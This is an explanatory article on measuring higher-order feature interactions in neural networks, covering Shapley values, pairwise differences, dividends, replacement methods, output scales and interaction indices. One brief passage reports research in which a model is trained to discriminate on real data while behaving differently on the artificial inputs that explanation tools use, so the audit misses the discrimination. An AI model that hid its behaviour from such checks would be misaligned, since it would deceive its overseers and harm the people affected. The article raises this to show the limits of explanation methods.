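# Measuring higher-order feature interactions in neural networks and testing them by causal intervention

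## What it means for two or more features to interact

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a score for how favourable the sentence is. Its response to two parts of the input together often differs from the sum of its responses to each part alone, and researchers call that difference an interaction. Interaction attribution measures these interactions, for pairs of inputs and for larger groups, to explain how the network arrived at a particular output. It extends feature attribution, an older practice that gives each part of the input a single score for its influence.

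Scores for single features can help check whether a model bases its predictions on words that connote a race, a gender or a religion. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) give this example in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, but add that such scores do not reveal a network's logic beyond the importance of each separate feature. They also expected strong interactions to be abundant in deep networks, because these networks are good at building complex representations out of simple inputs, such as filters out of pixels. If so, single-feature scores omit much of what a network does. Interaction scores recover some of it, but a large score describes only the network's output, and further experiments are needed to connect it with grammar or with any process inside the network.

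### Why one score per word misleads

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in long inputs, uses the example of a review sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress". A sentiment classifier rates it as positive. Methods that give each word one score assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", although neither word is positive by itself. If an experimenter hides "never", the classifier's score turns negative, because what remains is roughly "fails to impress". The positive rating depends on "never" and "fails" together, and separate scores for each word can't show that.

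A feature is a unit of input that an experimenter can keep or remove. Here it is a word, but elsewhere it can be a sentence, an image patch or a slice of sound. Masking removes a feature by replacing it with a neutral stand-in. Kang and colleagues use a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) uses padding tokens, which are normally filler, for text and silence for speech. The value function v(S) is the model's score when only the features in the set S are kept. Kang and colleagues begin with the opposite convention, in which S is the set of masked words, so a reader has to reverse the sets before comparing formulas. In a measurement of how two features act together, the context is the other features present.

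A toy game with invented scores shows the arithmetic. The features are "never" (a), "fails" (b) and "impress" (c), and the word "to" stays in place. The three features have eight subsets.

| Words kept | Score v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 3 |
| never, fails | 0 |
| never, impress | 0 |
| fails, impress | −2 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 |

If the words acted independently, the score of any combination would be the sum of its single-word scores, and the full phrase would score −1 − 2 + 3 = 0. It scores 4. Removing one word at a time from the full phrase doesn't account for this score either. The score drops by 6 without "never", by 4 without "fails" and by 4 without "impress", for a total of 14 rather than 4.

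The Shapley value is the standard way of sharing out the total without over- or undercounting. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups of players divide what they earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Put the players in a random order, let them join one by one, and record how much the group's worth changes when player i arrives. The average of that change over all orders is the player's value. As a formula, with N the set of all n players,

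$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup i)-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i. With three words, a given word comes first with probability 1/3, second after a particular other word with probability 1/6, and last with probability 1/3.

| Word added | To nothing (1/3) | To one other word (1/6 each) | To both others (1/3) | Shapley value |
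|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | +2 after "fails", −3 after "impress" | +6 | 1.5 |
| fails | −2 | +1 after "never", −5 after "impress" | +4 | 0 |
| impress | +3 | +1 after "never", 0 after "fails" | +4 | 2.5 |

The values sum to 4, the score of the full phrase, as the Shapley value guarantees. Adding "fails" changes the score by between 1 and 5 points in each of the four contexts, but the word receives zero because these changes cancel in the average. A word that made no difference in any context would also receive zero, so it would be impossible to distinguish from "fails" using the Shapley values alone.

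No list of three numbers can reproduce the eight scores by addition, so every method that gives one score per word loses some information. Changing how the Shapley method weights the orders would not fix this.

### The pairwise difference

Grabisch and Roubens, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, made the same complaint about games in 1999. A value, they wrote, measures the average that a player adds to coalitions and carries no information on how players cooperate. Their intuitive starting point is to compare the worth of two players together with the sum of their separate worths. If the pair is worth more than the sum, the players interact positively; if it is worth less, they interact negatively; if the two are equal, the players can act independently. But the pair may also join other players, so the comparison has to take in every coalition S that contains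 neither of them:

$$v(S\cup ij)-v(S\cup i)-v(S\cup j)+v(S).$$

Here ij is shorthand for the set of players i and j. The pairwise difference is what i adds when j is present, v(S∪ij) − v(S∪j), minus what i adds when j is absent, v(S∪i) − v(S). It is zero when the presence of j does not change what i adds.

With "impress" masked, the joint effect of "never" and "fails" is 0 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 3. With "impress" kept, it is 4 − 0 − (−2) + 3 = 9. The 9 is the difference between two effects of adding "fails", which lowers the score by 5 when only "impress" is present and raises it by 4 when "never" is present too. This joint effect, which the Shapley value of "fails" did not show, is the largest in the phrase, and its size depends on whether "impress" is kept.

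An interaction can be positive even when the combined sentiment is not. With no other words present, "never" and "fails" together score 0, but their interaction is positive because their separate scores add up to −3. A market in gloves, an example from Shapley's 1967 paper, shows both signs. A pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. An owner of a left glove and an owner of a right glove have a pairwise difference of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, since each needs the other. When one left glove is already present, two owners of right gloves have a pairwise difference of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, since either can complete the pair and the other then adds nothing. Positive interactions indicate complements and negative ones indicate substitutes, at least when each player's own contribution is positive.

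In the toy game the other two pairs change sign with the context.

| Pair | Third word masked | Third word kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| never, impress | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| fails, impress | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Averaging causes the earlier problem again, this time for pairs. "Fails" and "impress" interact in both contexts, but with opposite signs, so a single averaged score for the pair is zero. That score misses an interaction among all three words. In each row, keeping the third word raises the pairwise difference by 6, and this amount is the phrase's three-way interaction. (When no other words are present, it is also the group's Harsanyi dividend, which the section on choosing an index covers.) *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, explains that the amount is the same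 whichever word is treated as the third, because the three subtractions rearrange the same eight scores. Interactions among four or more features are defined the same way, by measuring how adding one feature changes the interaction of the rest. Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that when the three-way difference is zero, the three features do not interact simultaneously in that context, but pairs among them may still interact strongly.

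Dhamdhere and colleagues measured pair interactions in a neural classifier trained on film reviews, removing a word by setting the numbers that represent it to zero. From a hundred test examples, they picked word pairs with large interactions and expressed each interaction as a fraction of the total change in score between the full sentence and the empty one. The negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" came to 0.778. In "both inspiring and pure joy", the interaction by which "both" strengthens "inspiring" came to 0.1. Because these pairs were chosen for their large interactions, they show that such effects occur in the network but not how common they are.

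### Origins of the idea

Shapley published his value in 1953. In 1967 he described it as the only solution for such a game that satisfies simple postulates of symmetry (players with equal roles receive equal shares), efficiency (the shares add up to the total) and additivity (the value of two games added together is the sum of their values). It does not measure interactions between pairs. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, the first measure of interaction between two players is probably due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who introduced it in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), a paper mainly intended to help compute the values of large games. Owen's pair index is a weighted average of the pairwise difference over all contexts. In a three-player game the weights are equal, so the averages in the last column above are Owen's index for the toy game.

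The index received little attention until Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to groups of any size. When Grabisch and Roubens gave the first axioms for such indices in 1999, they wrote that, as far as they knew, game theorists had never considered interaction. A later history by Fujimoto and colleagues corrects this claim. The early applications were mostly in decision-making with several criteria, where analysts can use an index to determine whether two criteria reinforce or duplicate each other.

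To apply this to machine learning, we only need to replace players with features and the coalition's worth with the model's score. Shapley's postulates determine a unique value for each player, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that their natural extensions to interactions within groups do not determine a unique answer. Users therefore have to choose among several competing indices.

### Interaction in the model and correlation in the data

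Two features that tend to occur together are correlated in the data, though in ordinary speech they may seem to "interact". Correlation in the data and interaction in the model can each exist without the other.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example of interaction without correlation. The model is f = X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, the three features are statistically independent with an average of zero, and all three equal 1 in the input to explain. A removed feature takes its average value, 0. Keeping only X₂ or only X₃ then gives an output of 0, while keeping both gives 2, so their pairwise difference is 2, and it stays 2 when X₁ is present. This interaction comes entirely from the multiplication in the model. The Shapley values are all 1, because X₂ and X₃ equally split the 2 that their product term contributes, even though changing X₂ or X₃ at this input has twice the effect of the same change in X₁.

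The reverse case is a model that only adds, f = X₁ + X₂, with data in which X₂ always equals X₁. Both features again have an average of zero and both equal 1 in the input. If a removed feature takes its average value, the pairwise difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, as it should be for a sum. Some researchers instead replace a removed feature with its expected value given the remaining features. X₁ alone then gives 2, because it implies X₂, and X₂ alone also gives 2. The pairwise difference becomes 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, which indicates an interaction that the model does not contain. Value functions of this sort mix interactions in the model with correlations in the data, whereas fixed stand-ins, like those in the language experiments above, leave the correlations out of the calculation.

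Correlations between features can still shape the model during training, and any interactions that result are part of the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict house prices from thirteen features, then measured the interactions between pairs of features. Most of the influential pairs behaved as substitutes. For example, where the predicted price was below average, the separate effects were negative and the interaction was positive, so the two features together lowered the predicted price by less than the sum of their separate effects. They conjectured that this happened because the features were correlated. That is plausible, since when two features carry much the same information, either one adds little once the other is present.

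A strong association between features in the data does not guarantee a strong interaction in the model. Singhvi and colleagues found that BERT, a language model, showed less interaction between fragments of the same word than between other tokens, even though such fragments are very closely associated in text. They suggest that this is because the fragments are easy to predict from their surroundings.

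### What a joint effect is evidence for

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for each token at every layer. The attention heads in a layer move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens and adds a weighted mix of their information to that token's activations. The rest of a standard layer processes each token separately, so any effect that combines "never" with "fails" has to pass through attention heads.

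An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2, predicts the next token from the ones before it. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides. "Masked" here refers to how the model learns, but masking as a measuring technique works on both kinds of model.

Studies of interaction switch between three claims that need different evidence. The first is that one input's effect on the model's output depends on another input. The second is that the size of this interaction correlates with a known structure, such as syntax. The third and most ambitious is that a mechanism inside the network computes with that structure.

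Masking directly supports the claim of a joint response because it is an experiment. The researcher changes the input, holds everything else fixed and runs the same network again, so any difference in output can only come from the change. Comparing reviews that contain "never" with reviews that do not would give much weaker evidence, because those reviews also differ in many other ways. The finding holds for the input, stand-in and output score the researcher chose, and a different stand-in may give a different number. Within those limits, four runs are enough to establish a pairwise difference in one context.

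Measuring an interaction does not explain why the model responds to the features jointly, even in simple cases. In the review "A crisp psychological drama", Dhamdhere and colleagues found an interaction of 0.48 between "A" and "crisp", although "A" had almost no effect by itself. They interpreted this as a bonus for praise at the very start of a review. The masking experiment does not test that interpretation. Testing it would require moving the phrase elsewhere in the text and measuring the interaction again.

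Connecting interactions with syntax requires measuring many pairs of tokens and comparing their scores with an independent description of the grammar, as Singhvi and colleagues did for GPT-2 and BERT. They defined the syntactic distance between two tokens as the number of grammatical links between them. They compared pairs that were equally far apart in the text, because position had the largest influence on interaction. Wherever they found a statistically significant correlation, tokens that were closer in the grammar interacted more, and the correlations were stronger in BERT. They conclude that masked models rely more on syntax than autoregressive models do.

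The word "rely" is stronger than the measurement supports. Grammatically linked words tend to form familiar phrases, and Singhvi and colleagues also found that tokens within an idiom often interact more strongly than average. A network that had learned many word combinations but nothing resembling a parse tree could therefore show some correlation between interaction strength and syntactic distance. Better controls can make this explanation less plausible, and a later section examines how far they have done so.

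Masking the input cannot by itself settle the claim about mechanism. Every score in this section is calculated from v, which records only which outputs follow from which inputs. Suppose one program computes the eight scores of the toy game using a rule for negation, and another looks them up in a table. Both programs have the same Shapley values, pairwise differences and three-way interaction. New sentences would distinguish them, because the table has no entries for those sentences, but two networks that agree on every masked version of every sentence may still compute their outputs differently. Masking "never" can change activations in every layer at once, so a change in the output does not show which of the activation changes mattered.

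A claim about mechanism needs experiments on the network's internal parts. If a particular attention head carries the negation from "never" to "fails", then disabling that head (ablation) or giving it the activity it had on another sentence (patching) should change the joint effect in a predictable way. The same interaction arithmetic can be used in these experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that the players in the game used to compute Shapley values need not be pieces of input, and cites work that computes these values for single neurons. If S is a set of attention heads and v(S) is the model's score with only those heads active, the pairwise difference measures how two heads act together.

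## Deciding what to remove, how to remove it and which output to score

Every interaction in the previous section was computed from the value function v. To build v, a researcher has to decide what counts as one feature, what replaces a removed feature and which number to read from the model's output. Each of these decisions can create an interaction, erase it or reverse its sign, even though the network and the input stay the same.

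### The size of a feature

Tokens are not always whole words. Suppose a word split into two tokens adds 3 points to a score. If either token alone is enough for the full effect, the interaction between them is 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. If neither has an effect without the other, the interaction is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3. A researcher who masks only whole words will measure the word's effect of 3 but miss the interaction in both cases.

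Merging features also changes how they interact with the rest of the input. In the toy game of the previous section, "never fails" can serve as a single feature. It scores 0 alone, "impress" scores 3 and the full phrase scores 4, so the interaction is 4 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 1. With separate words, this 1 is the sum of the pairwise interactions of "impress" with "never" (−2) and with "fails" (−3), and the three-way interaction (6). Merging the words hides three effects that mostly cancel, and it makes the three-way interaction part of a pairwise one. The order of an interaction therefore depends on the chosen units as well as on the network.

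Kang and colleagues used different units for different tasks. They masked single words in film reviews, whole sentences in a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the cells of a six-by-eight grid in a photograph of a dog with a basketball. Sentences suit the Wikipedia test because human annotators marked the ones needed for each answer. They also keep the number of features down. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs, while 400 words form 79,800. But masking whole sentences hides interactions within them. In a reworded trolley problem, where the runaway trolley is heading away from the people on the track, Kang and colleagues masked single words and found a sizeable three-way interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet" in a small Llama model. Masking whole sentences would have counted it as part of one sentence's effect. An image grid can instead split one object,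 such as the dog, into several features, much as a tokenizer splits a word.

It makes sense to mask all of a word's tokens together unless the question is about the tokens themselves. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that scores for tokens, words and larger groups are not directly comparable unless the study states how it grouped them.

### What replaces a removed feature

Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a fluent sentence but moves every later word forward by one position. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the positions, but for BERT, which was trained with mask tokens, the token signals a missing word rather than no word at all. A network trained without mask tokens has no learned response to them. Padding has no effect if the network's attention skips it, but otherwise it acts like an unfamiliar extra word. Kang and colleagues describe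 a mask token in their main text but give the token for unknown words in their appendix, so it is unclear which one they used.

For numerical inputs, the effect of the stand-in has an exact formula. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, consider a model whose only interaction is a product term, β·x₁·x₂. If fixed baseline values b₁ and b₂ replace removed features, the interaction is

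$$\beta\,(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2).$$

With β = 1 and both features equal to 1, baselines of 0 and 0 give an interaction of 1. Changing b₁ to 2 gives −1. Changing b₁ to 1 gives 0, because the baseline then equals the original value and nothing is removed. The same problem occurs in images when a black square covers a region that was already dark. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred or average image. More generally, it argues that different baselines answer different questions, so a result that changes with the baseline is a failure only if the study didn't state the baseline or presented the result as the only correct one.

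A fully masked input is not necessarily neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which scored 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. With all the words removed, the score was still 0.54, which they interpret as a bias towards positive reviews. The score of the empty input is one of the four terms in any pairwise difference measured without context. If a different replacement for the removed words brought that score to 0 and left the other three terms unchanged, every such difference would be 0.54 lower.

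Drawing replacements at random from the data avoids relying on a single replacement, but the resulting average can be hard to interpret. Oh (2026) gives an example in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* One model outputs 1 when both of its features are high, and another outputs 1 when at least one is high. Each feature is high in half of the data. Oh explains the first model on an input with one high and one low feature, and the second on an input with two high features. The interaction is −0.25 in both cases, although in the first model a low feature stops the other from affecting the output, while in the second either feature can substitute for the other. A fixed baseline with both features low, which random draws produce only a quarter of the time, separates the cases, giving 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

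### Independent or conditional replacement

Random replacements can ignore the features that remain or take them into account. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and the researcher keeps a height of two metres and removes the weight. Independent replacement draws a weight from the whole population, perhaps that of a small child. Conditional replacement draws only from the weights of people about two metres tall. If f is the model, x_S the kept values and X a random row of the data, the two value functions are

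$$v_{\text{ind}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{-S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

Marginal and conditional replacement agree when the features are independent. In the previous section, conditional replacement produced an interaction of −2 between two identical features in a model that only adds them. The formulas of Fumagalli and colleagues extend this to weaker correlations. Take two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, both equal to 1 in the input. The conditional interaction is −2ρ for X₁ + X₂ and 1 − 3ρ for X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂. At a correlation of one third, the second model's measured interaction is therefore zero, even though the model contains the interaction term X₁X₂.

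| Model (ρ = 1/3) | Fixed average value | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |

The value is 1.33 because independent replacement usually takes the new values for all removed features from the same row, so these values keep their correlation with each other but lose their connection to the kept features.

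Researchers disagree about which method is right because they disagree about what a score should describe. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) recounts a debate about indirect influence. Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature even when changing it never changes the model's output, because it carries information about features that do matter. Some see this as an advantage, since it exposes influence through proxies, while others call it paradoxical. In an experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues, the model used three features and ignored a fourth, but when the correlation between all four was 0.9, conditional replacement gave the ignored feature as large an individual effect as the others.

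*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither independent nor conditional replacement is right in general. Independent replacement credits only the inputs the model responds to (true to the model), while conditional replacement also reflects how the inputs occur together (true to the data). *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) cites a study of gene expression in blood cancer that aimed to learn about the disease, in which conditional replacement identified more of the relevant genes. The 2023 paper also offers a compromise that splits a feature's Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features.

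Independent replacement or a fixed stand-in is the better default for studying how a network processes its input. A method that finds interactions in pure addition can't show that the network does more than add its inputs. Oh's experiments also support this default. Oh trained models on data with one known interacting pair, one member of which was strongly correlated with a third feature. Conditional sampling ranked the true pair first for 79% of inputs to random forests and 84% of inputs to boosted trees, which Oh reports as a decline from independent sampling. However, Oh's sampler was simple and drew from the data rows closest to the input on two features. A better sampler might improve these results, but it is not obvious which one to use. *shapiq* (2024), which presents a software library for Shapley interactions, describes conditional distributions as hard to estimate and cites a benchmark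 in which no method was clearly best.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

Conditional replacement avoids unrealistic inputs, such as a two-metre person with a toddler's weight or a review in which half the words are mask tokens. The network still scores such inputs, but they do not occur in the training data, so training never corrected those scores. An interaction calculated from them may describe how the network handles damaged text rather than how it processes ordinary reviews.

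*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how this gap can be deliberately exploited. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Ordinary networks aren't trained to switch behaviour in this way, but the attack proves that behaviour on masked inputs can differ completely from behaviour on natural ones.

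The best reply is that a joint response measured on damaged text is still a response of the same network, so only its relevance to ordinary text is in doubt. Several remedies reduce the doubt:

- A generative model can fill the gaps with plausible content. This brings back the problems of conditional replacement, and the researcher also has to check the quality of the generative model.
- The stand-in can be one that the network met in training, such as the mask token for BERT, although BERT's training hid only a small share of the words in each text.
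- The researcher can leave most of the input in place. A pairwise difference in the full context needs three masked inputs, none of which lacks more than two features. A group of five needs 31, and the most damaged lacks all five.
- An ordinary word can replace the removed one, for example "often" instead of "never". The result then applies to that contrast and not to the absence of the word.

No removal method is reliable alone, but an interaction that keeps its sign whether tokens are masked, deleted or swapped for natural replacements is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Replacing activations inside a network raises a similar problem, which a later section covers.

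### The output scale

A classifier's output can be expressed as logits, probabilities or log-odds. A logit is the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. Suppose the log-odds of a positive review are 0 with neither of two features present, 2 with either one alone, and 4 with both.

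| Scale | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 | −0.46 |

The features are additive on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale they look like substitutes, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the first feature has already raised it close to that limit. Confident classifiers will show many negative interactions of this kind. Features can also be additive in probability but not in log-odds. If four runs of one network give probabilities of 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.90, the interaction is zero in probability, about 0.50 in log-odds and −0.09 in log-probability.

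Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. With "impress" kept in the toy game, adding "fails" lowers the score when "never" is absent and raises it when "never" is present. Both directions stay the same on every such scale, so the interaction between the two words stays positive. A reversal like this is stronger evidence of joint processing than an effect that changes only in size.

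The logit of a single class can be a misleading score, because a two-class network often computes one logit per class and its probabilities depend only on the difference between them. If masking a word raises both logits by the same amount, the positive logit changes but the prediction does not. Kang and colleagues used the positive logit for film reviews. For the trolley problem, which asked for a "True" or "False" answer, they avoided this issue by using the difference between the log-probabilities of the two words.

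Longer generated answers don't come with a single number to score, so Kang and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer to the full input when given each masked input. They used the average log-probability per token for question answering and a log-probability for the photograph. For a fixed answer, an average and a total differ only by a constant factor, so switching between them rescales every interaction equally. The score falls when masking leads the model to a different answer, but it can also fall when the model would give the same answer in other words.

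Log-odds suit questions about how a network adds up evidence, and probabilities suit questions about decisions that depend on a probability threshold. No scale is correct for every purpose, so a claim that features interact is incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Masking changes a model's input without changing what the input describes. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ice cream sales and drownings. Both increase in hot weather, so a model without temperature data may predict more drownings when ice cream sales rise. Changing the sales figure would then change the prediction, even though banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

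Cheng and colleagues also worked out when an effect on the model does indicate a cause in the world. They compare the model's predictions with a feature on and off, hold the other features constant and average the difference over the data. This average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold:

- The model reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features exactly.
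- The data contain no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.
- The statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure, with no accidental cancellations.

Interactions make the last condition important. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, both coins are causes, but each has an average effect of zero. When some causes are unobserved but have observed proxies, Cheng and colleagues find that the test still works but gives some false positives. When a cause has no observed parent or proxy, they conclude that no causal interpretation is possible.

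Their theorem covers single features. Its conditions should also support a causal reading of pairwise differences, because the model's prediction for a combination of values would then match the outcome of setting the features to those values. This holds only for combinations that occur in the data, which is another reason to worry about unnatural inputs.

Causal links between features also complicate the choice of replacement method. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, consider a feature X₁ that influences both the output and a second feature, X₂. Independent replacement misses the influence that X₁ has through X₂. With conditional replacement, keeping X₂ wrongly changes the expected value of X₁, even though X₂ does not cause X₁. They assign credit to the causal links instead of the features, but this requires a known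 causal graph. If a claim is only about the model, independent replacement is not wrong to leave out the influence through X₂, because the model receives X₂ as an input.

Even a good model can contain interactions that don't exist in the world. Oh trained models on noisy data from a purely additive function and measured the interactions in them. The true function showed none, but random forests showed spurious ones of up to about 0.07 standard deviations of the output. Oh also found, in a model of medical insurance charges, that the interaction between smoking and the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. This finding describes the fitted model, and would apply to patients or insurers only if conditions like those of Cheng and colleagues held.

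### Settings to report and vary

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies, but the checklist is not an agreed standard. The items that define the value function apply directly to interactions.

| Setting | Report | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The unit, and the grouping of tokens into words or phrases | A finer or coarser unit |
| Removal | The exact stand-in; fixed, independent or conditional replacement; the number of random draws | At least one other stand-in, preferably a natural one |
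| Output | The class or answer, and the scale | A second scale |

The checklist also includes random seeds, a measure of uncertainty and any known failure modes, such as correlated features. When two methods disagree about the same prediction, the survey recommends checking that they used the same output, features, replacement rule and baseline, and that sampling error is small, before treating the disagreement as real.

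Changing the stand-in or the unit requires new runs of the network, so a study with limited compute may have to restrict these checks to its largest interactions. Adding a second output scale requires no new runs if the researcher has saved the logits for every class.

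## Choosing an interaction index

Once a researcher has fixed the features, the stand-in and the output, the value function v is a list of scores, one for every subset of features. An interaction index is a rule that turns this list into one number per group of features. In the toy game, the interaction between "never" and "impress" was −2 with "fails" masked and 4 with "fails" kept. Indices weight these two contexts differently when combining them into a single number, and for this pair the results differ even in sign.

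### Dividends

The Harsanyi dividend of a set, also called its Möbius coefficient, is what the set contributes beyond all its proper subsets. It equals the set's score minus the dividends of those subsets, so we compute dividends from the smallest sets upwards.

| Words kept | Score | Sum of smaller dividends | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| impress | 3 | 0 | 3 |
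| never, fails | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| never, impress | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| fails, impress | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| never, fails, impress | 4 | −2 | 6 |

The same calculation in one step is

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For a pair, the dividend is the pairwise difference with every other feature masked. Adding the dividends of all subsets of S gives back v(S), so the dividends contain the same information as the original scores. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set, so "Impress" receives 3 − 2/2 − 3/2 + 6/3 = 2.5, as before. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend this simple form to newcomers over the usual definition.

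Dividends have two drawbacks as explanations. A twenty-word text has over a million dividends, and a pair's dividend depends on four inputs that each keep at most two words, and these are the inputs least like natural text. Researchers therefore usually set a maximum order, often 2, and report scores only for groups up to that size. An order-2 index must still account for the larger dividends, so it has to add the toy phrase's three-way dividend of 6 to the scores of the pairs or the single words. Without that 6, the scores would add up to −2 instead of 4, and a positive review would look negative.

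### What the standard axioms leave open

Two of Shapley's postulates, symmetry and additivity, carry over directly from single features to groups. Additivity usually appears as linearity, which also requires the scores to scale with the value function. Two further axioms complete the standard set:

- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score has no interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a broader version that also covers a feature that always adds the same amount.
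- Efficiency: the scores of all groups up to the maximum order add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the full and the fully masked input.

These axioms allow more than one index for groups. In the toy game, an index could split the three-way dividend of 6 by giving 2 to each of the three pairs, or by giving 3 to each pair and −1 to each word. Both splits add up to 6 and treat the words alike. Each index below adds a requirement, and some drop efficiency to meet it.

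All four indices use the interaction of a group S in a context T, written Δ_S v(T). For a pair this is the pairwise difference from the first section, and for larger groups it is the corresponding difference of differences.

### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens defined this index by fusing the group S into one artificial player. The players join in a random order, and the index is the average interaction of S in the context of those who arrived before it:

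$$I_{\mathrm{SII}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T).$$

For pairs, this is Owen's index, so the toy game's scores are the averages from the first section: 6 for "never" and "fails", 1 for "never" and "impress", and 0 for "fails" and "impress".

The additional requirement is the recursive axiom, under which the interaction of two features equals the Shapley value of one with the other always present, minus its Shapley value with the other absent. The Shapley value of "never" is 4 with "fails" always present and −2 with "fails" absent. The difference is 6, as required.

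This axiom conflicts with efficiency. The index gives single words their Shapley values, which already add up to the total score of 4. To preserve that total, the pairs would have to sum to zero in every game, but here they sum to 7. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes the sum of three features plus c times their product. They expected each pair to receive c/3, but the index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 1.5c. For a pure product of n features, the pairs' values add up to n/2 times the product's actual effect.

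One repair subtracts half of each pair's score from the single score of each feature in the pair. In the model just described, this changes each feature's own effect from 1 to 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its formula.) The n-Shapley values extend this repair to higher orders. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that these values are built on the Shapley interaction index and satisfy an extended form of efficiency. In the toy game, the repair changes the single scores from 1.5, 0 and 2.5 to −2, −3 and 2.

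### The Shapley-Taylor interaction index

The Shapley-Taylor interaction index (STII) of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. Groups below the maximum order k receive exactly their dividends. Groups of size k receive an average over contexts:

$$I_{\mathrm{STII}}(S)=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T),\qquad |S|=k.$$

This average also comes from random orders, but without fusing the pair. The context is the set of features that arrive before both members of the pair. With three words, the third arrives before both in one third of the orders, so the empty context has weight 2/3. "Never" and "fails" receive 3·2/3 + 9/3 = 5, "never" and "impress" receive 0, and "fails" and "impress" receive −1. The single words keep −1, −2 and 3, and the six values add up to 4.

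The extra requirement is the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to a value function with a single interaction, which equals a constant when every member of a set T is present and zero otherwise. Every proper subset of T with fewer than k members must then receive a score of zero. As a result, higher-order dividends never affect lower-order scores, and each group of size k inside T receives an equal share. The name refers to a Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. The derivatives correspond to dividends, and the top-order scores include the remainder. With k = 1 the index is the Shapley value, and with k = n it is the full list of dividends.

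Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that scores of order k also contain interactions of higher orders. *Faith-Shap* objects both that, when k = 2, the single-feature scores reflect only what a feature does alone and that the pair scores have to account for everything else.

### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap starts from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose we try to predict the score of every subset by adding one number per feature. With suitable weights on the subsets, the numbers with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap extends the prediction to groups of up to ℓ features:

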